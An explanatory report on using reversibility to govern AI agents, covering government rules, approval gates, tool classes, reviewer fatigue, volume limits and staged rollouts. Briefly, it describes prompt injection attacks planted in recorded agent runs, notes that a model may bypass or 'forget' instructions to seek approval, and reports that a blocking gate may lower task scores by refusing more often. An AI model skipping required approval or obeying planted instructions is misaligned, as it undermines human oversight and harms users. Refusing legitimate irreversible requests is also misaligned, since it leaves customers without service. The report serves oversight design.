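A company should be more careful about letting an AI system act when the system's mistakes would be hard to undo, such as when an agent makes an accusation that the company can't fully withdraw. Several governments have built this principle into their rules. A deployer can forbid some actions and require a person's approval for others. It can also limit the number of decisions the system makes so that its staff could repair the likely errors.

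### Rules that already depend on reversibility

Canada has one of the most detailed rules. Before a federal department uses software to make or support a decision about someone's rights or benefits, it must fill in a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the levels partly by how long the effects last and whether they are reversible.

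| Level | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Expert review before launch | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | "reversible and brief" | The software may decide alone | None | No special approval |
| II | "likely reversible and short-term" | The software may decide alone | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | "difficult to reverse", and ongoing | A person | At least one expert | The department's most senior official |
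| IV | "irreversible and perpetual" | A person | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government has since amended the directive. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting AI risk management to Canadian rules, existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. An earlier draft of the changes, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), left the wording on reversibility nearly unchanged and added that appeals should be "timely, effective, and easy to access". It also kept the rule requiring a human decision at the top two levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still described this rule in November 2026, citing the 2023 text.

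The scoring gives reversibility less weight than these descriptions suggest, so a permanent effect doesn't guarantee a high level. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Twenty of them, worth up to 52 points, concern the system's effects, including how reversible those effects are. A system that got all 52 points and no others would score 31%, which is Level II, where the software may decide alone. In practice, a system with such severe effects would probably also get points for its data and design.

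A department can also cut its score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, such as audit trails and an appeals process. A project with 98 risk points would fall from 58% to 49%, and apparently from Level III to Level II, so it would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The instructions tell staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that doesn't know whether it could reverse its decisions can therefore get the same score as one that has tested whether it could.

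The 2023 text does not require a department to show before launch that it could find and correct thousands of wrong decisions. The recovery plans it requires at higher levels are for keeping the service running if the software is unavailable. A human decision-maker provides some protection, but Michigan's unemployment agency had to reverse many fraud findings even when an investigator had taken part.

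The directive does not cover some systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria, and the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. An agency running something like Robodebt would have had a weak case for calling the averaging just a calculation, because the software also helped decide whom to pursue.

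The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses reversibility as one factor in deciding which kinds of AI system need strict regulation. Article 7(2) lists what the European Commission must consider before adding new uses to the Act's high-risk list, including whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical means available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights can never count as easily reversible, so a company can't defend a discriminatory hiring tool by saying that it could offer the applicant a job later. The Commission must also consider whether EU law already provides effective redress, not counting claims for damages.

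Article 7 covers whole categories of system, so it doesn't help a deployer decide which of an agent's actions need approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is more useful for that, although it is voluntary. It reached version 1.5 in May. Under the framework, a deployer whose agent can change data or systems should consider "whether such modifications are easily reversed". Rescheduling a meeting is easy to reverse, but emailing an outsider or signing a contract is not. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

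One of its case studies comes from Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

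Dayos treats everything in the first group as fully reversible, which seems too generous for access requests. If the agent gives an impostor access to a payroll folder, an engineer can revoke the access in seconds, but the impostor keeps whatever they have copied. The agent asks the user to confirm each action, which doesn't help here because the user is the impostor. Dayos also audits a sample of these requests, but the audit would come after the copying.

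### When to ask a person first

An *approval gate* is a rule that makes an agent wait for human consent before certain actions. Since each request takes up an employee's time and delays the task, the deployer has to choose which actions are worth it. As an illustration, it could ask whenever the cost of asking is below

q × m × ((1 − s)L + R)

where q is the chance that the action is wrong, m is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from a wrong action, s is the share of that loss the deployer can recover, and R is the cost of recovering it.

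Suppose a wrong action causes a $10,000 loss, the agent is wrong 1% of the time, and a reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes. If the deployer can recover 95% of the loss by spending $200, each uncaught mistake costs $500 in unrecovered losses plus the $200, or $700 in total. Reviewing the action then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $700, or $5.60. If the deployer can recover nothing, review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $80. A ten-minute review by someone who costs $60 an hour comes to $10, so the deployer should require review for the irreversible action and let the agent take the reversible one without it.

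This result depends on an accurate estimate of s. If s is 0.48, as in the earlier recovery-chain example, asking for a review is worth $43.20, more than four times its $10 cost. A deployer that assumed s was 0.95 would have skipped the review.

The chance of error also varies from case to case. When the property company's agent searched for its tenant and found two people with the same name, it was much more likely to be wrong than usual. If q is 20% in such cases, asking is worth $112 even when the company can recover 95% of the loss. The software can easily detect when a search returns two people, and it should ask whenever that happens.

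The test leaves out the harm done when a reviewer wrongly refuses an action. It also works only if L includes everyone's losses. A false default may cost the property company almost nothing but prevent the stranger from getting a mortgage, so a company that counted only its own losses would hardly ever ask for review.

### Grave harms and the value of waiting

An average loss is a poor guide to rare disasters because nobody knows how rare they are. Suppose an agent's mistake could kill someone, and the deployer sets L at $10 million. If the deployer believes the chance is one in ten million, asking is worth 80 cents, which is less than almost any review costs. But 1,000 test runs without a fatal mistake are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as 0.3%, and at that rate asking is worth $24,000. The deployer can't start cautiously and learn the true rate from its mistakes,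 as it could with recoverable errors, because the first mistake would kill someone.

Even when the probabilities are known, acting now can be the wrong choice. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored afterwards. They showed that if better information may arrive later, preserving the area has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because it keeps both choices available.

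Suppose an agency wants to destroy its paper files after software has scanned them. Destroying them would save $100,000 in storage. But there is a 40% chance that the software missed important pages, in which case the agency would end up $120,000 worse off. The average gain from destroying the files now is 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $120,000, or $12,000, so destroying them now passes a test based on average losses.

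The agency could instead spend a year checking the scans, which would use up $10,000 of the savings. It would then destroy the files only if the scans were good, for an average gain of 0.6 × $90,000, or $54,000. Waiting is worth $42,000 more, minus whatever the checking costs. If nobody checks the scans during that year, the agency will have paid for more storage without learning anything.

Taken too far, this reasoning would forbid almost everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that could cause serious harm, gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, usually carries serious risks. Forbidding software that looks for tumours could leave some tumours undiscovered, and the resulting deaths would be as irreversible as deaths from the software's mistakes. In *Irreversible and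 Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defended a narrower principle, under which people pay a limited premium to avoid irreversible harm and keep their options open.

The narrower version seems right for AI systems. It suggests looking for a use that keeps most of the benefit and leaves the irreversible step to a person. A hospital could let software flag suspicious scans for a second look without letting it send patients home. The flags can only add to what the radiologists find, as long as the radiologists don't start to rely on them.

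### Classifying an agent's tools

A deployer has to know which actions are irreversible before applying a rule about them. Waghmare and Sufi, whose recovery experiments showed how a rollback can erase a colleague's work, also built a registry of 536 tools that agents can use. They divided the tools into five classes and suggested a rule for each class. Unlike the four-class system described earlier, theirs has a separate class for actions that only a person or an outside process can reverse, such as changes to access rights.

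| Class | Number of tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | Act alone |
| Restorable | 31 | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | 39 | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | 115 | Never act alone |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are classed as irreversible and only 15% as restorable. But these labels are drafts. When Sufi, one of the paper's authors, rated 148 of the tools, he agreed with the registry on only 75 (51%). He chose a more serious class for 67 and a less serious one for six. His sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, but he put only two of the 148 in that class.

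The review is weak evidence about which labels are right. Sufi approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings, and at least one suggestion wrongly treated a browser search tool as harmless, although the tool can also write to a file. Much of the disagreement was about assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change before anyone reversed it. A deployer can answer that question for its own systems more easily than someone compiling a general registry can.

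Labels from the tools' own developers can't replace the registry. Waghmare and Sufi compared their registry with the standard hints that developers attach to tools, which can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but can't indicate whether someone could compensate for its effects. For 20 of the 481 tools they could compare, a deployer relying on the hints would have let the agent act without approval when the registry required it. For another 41, the hints would have led to a request for approval that the registry didn't require.

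They then applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to see when each rule would have made the agent stop and ask for approval. In 949 of the runs, somebody had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 of these.

| When the agent has to ask | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions it would have asked about (of 29) |
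|---|---|---|
| Only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| According to the five classes and what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 |

The classes produced nine more approval requests than the simple rule of asking before every change. They also caught 11 more attack actions, but all 11 were visits to web pages, which can leak data if the agent has already read something private. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the classes caught 18 attacks, the same as the simple rule. The runs were recordings, so they can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

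The number of requests probably stayed the same because agents in these tests made few changes that the deployer could simply undo. Saving a copy of each file before the agent added to it would have removed only one request from the ordinary runs. A deployer that wants fewer interruptions therefore has to change the tools so that more actions are reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for an hour.

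### When approval becomes routine

Irreversible actions seem to be rare in everyday use. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model to classify almost a million actions that agents had taken through its public interface, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The figure is rough because the model saw limited context, and almost half of the activity was software engineering, where programmers can undo most edits. In the registry, 21% of tools are irreversible, but agents use some tools far more often than others, so the two figures are compatible. If 0.8% is about right, a gate for irreversible actions alone would produce about eight requests for every 1,000 actions.

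A gate before every change would produce many more requests. In the recorded runs, it meant about 1.6 per task. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would generate nearly 1,600 requests, and one employee working an eight-hour day would have about 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to check a contract.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of the coding agent's permission requests. People who almost always click the same button tend to click it faster, though the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests. A perfect reviewer of an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would approve 99%. IMDA lists alert fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, as risks of constant approval. The latest version of its guidance recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the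 agent and how quickly they respond.

Fatigue reduces m in the approval test, so asking for approval too often can make every request less valuable. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, 10 of them irreversible and 90 mostly recoverable, with the same losses and 1% error rate as before. Each irreversible action then loses $100 to mistakes on average, and each recoverable one loses $7. If the reviewer sees only the 10 irreversible actions and catches 80% of the mistakes, the gate prevents an average of $800 of harm a day. If the reviewer sees all 100 and, being tired, catches 30%, the gate prevents 0.3 × ($1,000 + $630), or $489, and requires ten times as many reviews.

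A deployer can measure m, the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches, by mixing fake requests with known mistakes into the queue. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 50, m is about 0.4. The software must discard these requests whatever the reviewer decides, so that a missed mistake is never carried out. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, which may also keep them more attentive.

As some users gain experience with an agent, they stop approving each action and instead watch it work, stepping in when needed. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Supervising an agent this way seems sensible for code, where a programmer who notices a mistake a minute later can usually undo it.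 It wouldn't work for bank transfers that are final as soon as the agent sends them.

When approval is required, software outside the model should enforce it. IMDA points out that a model may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first. A payment system can block any payment that a person hasn't signed, whether or not the model follows that instruction.

### Limiting volume to what staff can repair

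An approval gate controls single actions, but even cheap and reversible mistakes become hard to undo when there are too many of them. A deployer can avoid a backlog like the Dutch one by limiting the volume of decisions in advance. As an illustration, it could require that

decisions per month × error rate × months to detection ≤ cases repaired per month × acceptable months of waiting

The number of people a system wrongs before somebody notices a fault should not exceed the number staff can help within an acceptable time. Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, a fault takes three months to detect, staff can repair 300 cases a month, and nobody should wait more than six months for a repair. Staff can then repair 1,800 cases in time, so the system can make at most 1,800 wrong decisions in the three months before detection, or 600 a month. At a 2% error rate, that limits it to 30,000 decisions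 a month.

The deployer could triple this limit to 90,000 by detecting faults in one month instead of three, which supports the earlier argument for weekly audits. Halving the error rate or doubling the repair staff would raise it to 60,000.

The calculation assumes that the deployer stops the system when it detects the fault. If the system keeps running, it wrongs another 600 people a month while staff repair 300, so the backlog keeps growing. The six months also start at detection, so the first people wronged could wait nine months. If the deployer wants nobody to wait more than six months after the mistake, only three months remain for repairs and the limit falls to 15,000.

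The formula also counts every case as repairable. If 1% of wrong decisions cause irreparable harm, such as lasting damage from a missed treatment, a system running at its limit would harm about 18 people this way before anyone noticed. Deployers who choose a volume are also choosing how many such cases to accept, even if few would want to write that number down. They therefore need a separate, much lower limit for decisions that could cause this kind of harm.

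### Releasing a system in stages

A new system's error rate is unknown, so its first limit should be low. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) describes the pilot, which began on 5 October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

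The first stage is an approval gate, and the later stages rely on correcting mistakes after they happen. Correcting mistakes afterward suits these treatments because a poorly chosen skin cream usually causes irritation that fades when the patient stops using it. It would be much riskier for a blood thinner, because the patient could be bleeding by the time the physician read the file.

The patient numbers are too small to find rare mistakes reliably. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there is a 39% chance that at least one will occur among the first 100 patients and a 92% chance among the first 500. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not occur until the physician was checking only a sample. Stages based only on patient numbers can also pass too quickly. If 50 people a day signed up, the system would reach its 500th patient in ten days,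 before some slow reactions could appear. A minimum length for each stage would help, as would a rule for returning to the previous stage if errors rise.

A deployer can combine stages with the volume limit by calculating the limit from the highest error rate consistent with its evidence. After 100 correct decisions in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which gives a limit of 20,000 decisions a month with the same staff and detection time as before. After 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%, which raises the limit to 100,000. This works only if the early cases resemble the later ones. HMRC's child benefit pilot used experienced staff and a payroll check that the full rollout moved to the end of the process, so the pilot's error rate was a poor guide to the rollout's.

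### How these limits can fail

Small reversible errors can add up to irreversible harm. An agency can easily refund a wrongful $40 deduction, but four in one month may leave somebody short on rent, and a refund won't reverse an eviction. Canada's questionnaire rates one system at a time, so it could miss the combined effect of several Level I systems on the same family. Similarly, an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without asking can make 50 purchases of $99, for a total of $4,950. Deployers should also set limits per day and per affected person.

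People may also become careless about actions they believe they can undo, but this would outweigh the benefit of recoverability only if they made many more errors. In the earlier example, a 1% error rate costs an average of $100 per irreversible action and $7 per recoverable one. Making the action recoverable would raise the average cost only if the error rate then rose above about 14%.

Wrongly labelling an action as reversible is dangerous because the deployer drops its precautions but can't undo the harm. For example, Waghmare and Sufi labelled Git's commit tool restorable, although the unfinished merge in their own tests was an exception. A deployer should treat an action as reversible only if its staff have recently reversed an action of that kind under realistic conditions. It could also charge the cost of repairs to the team that runs the agent, so that the team has a reason to prevent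 mistakes even when others can fix them.

Strict limits also prevent agents from doing useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested software that blocks any change that can't be adequately reversed. For each tool, a person records in advance what would reverse its effects and how much would be lost. The software then searches for a sequence of reversing steps and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.8, the software blocks the change. For example, if cancelling a booking loses 30% of its value, the score is at most 0.7 and the agent can't make the booking.

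They tried the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The gains were largest for weaker models on the airline tasks, where one model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. The strongest models on the airline tasks did worse with the gate, and one of them fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on the shop's tasks. These scores measure whether the agent completed the task, not how much harm the gate prevented. Some of the gains may have come simply from refusing more often.

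The losses may occur because customers often want something irreversible. Someone who asks a shop to cancel an order doesn't want the agent to refuse because it couldn't restore the order later. Asking the customer to confirm would prevent many accidents without blocking the request. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks for confirmation, but they have reliable comparisons only for the version that refuses.

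A volume limit also makes some people wait longer for decisions, but the deployer can work out what it would take to raise the limit. Suppose 50,000 people a month need decisions and the limit is 30,000. The other 20,000 have to wait for staff to process their cases by hand. The deployer could raise the limit to 50,000 by hiring enough people to repair 500 cases a month instead of 300, or by detecting faults in about eight weeks instead of three months.
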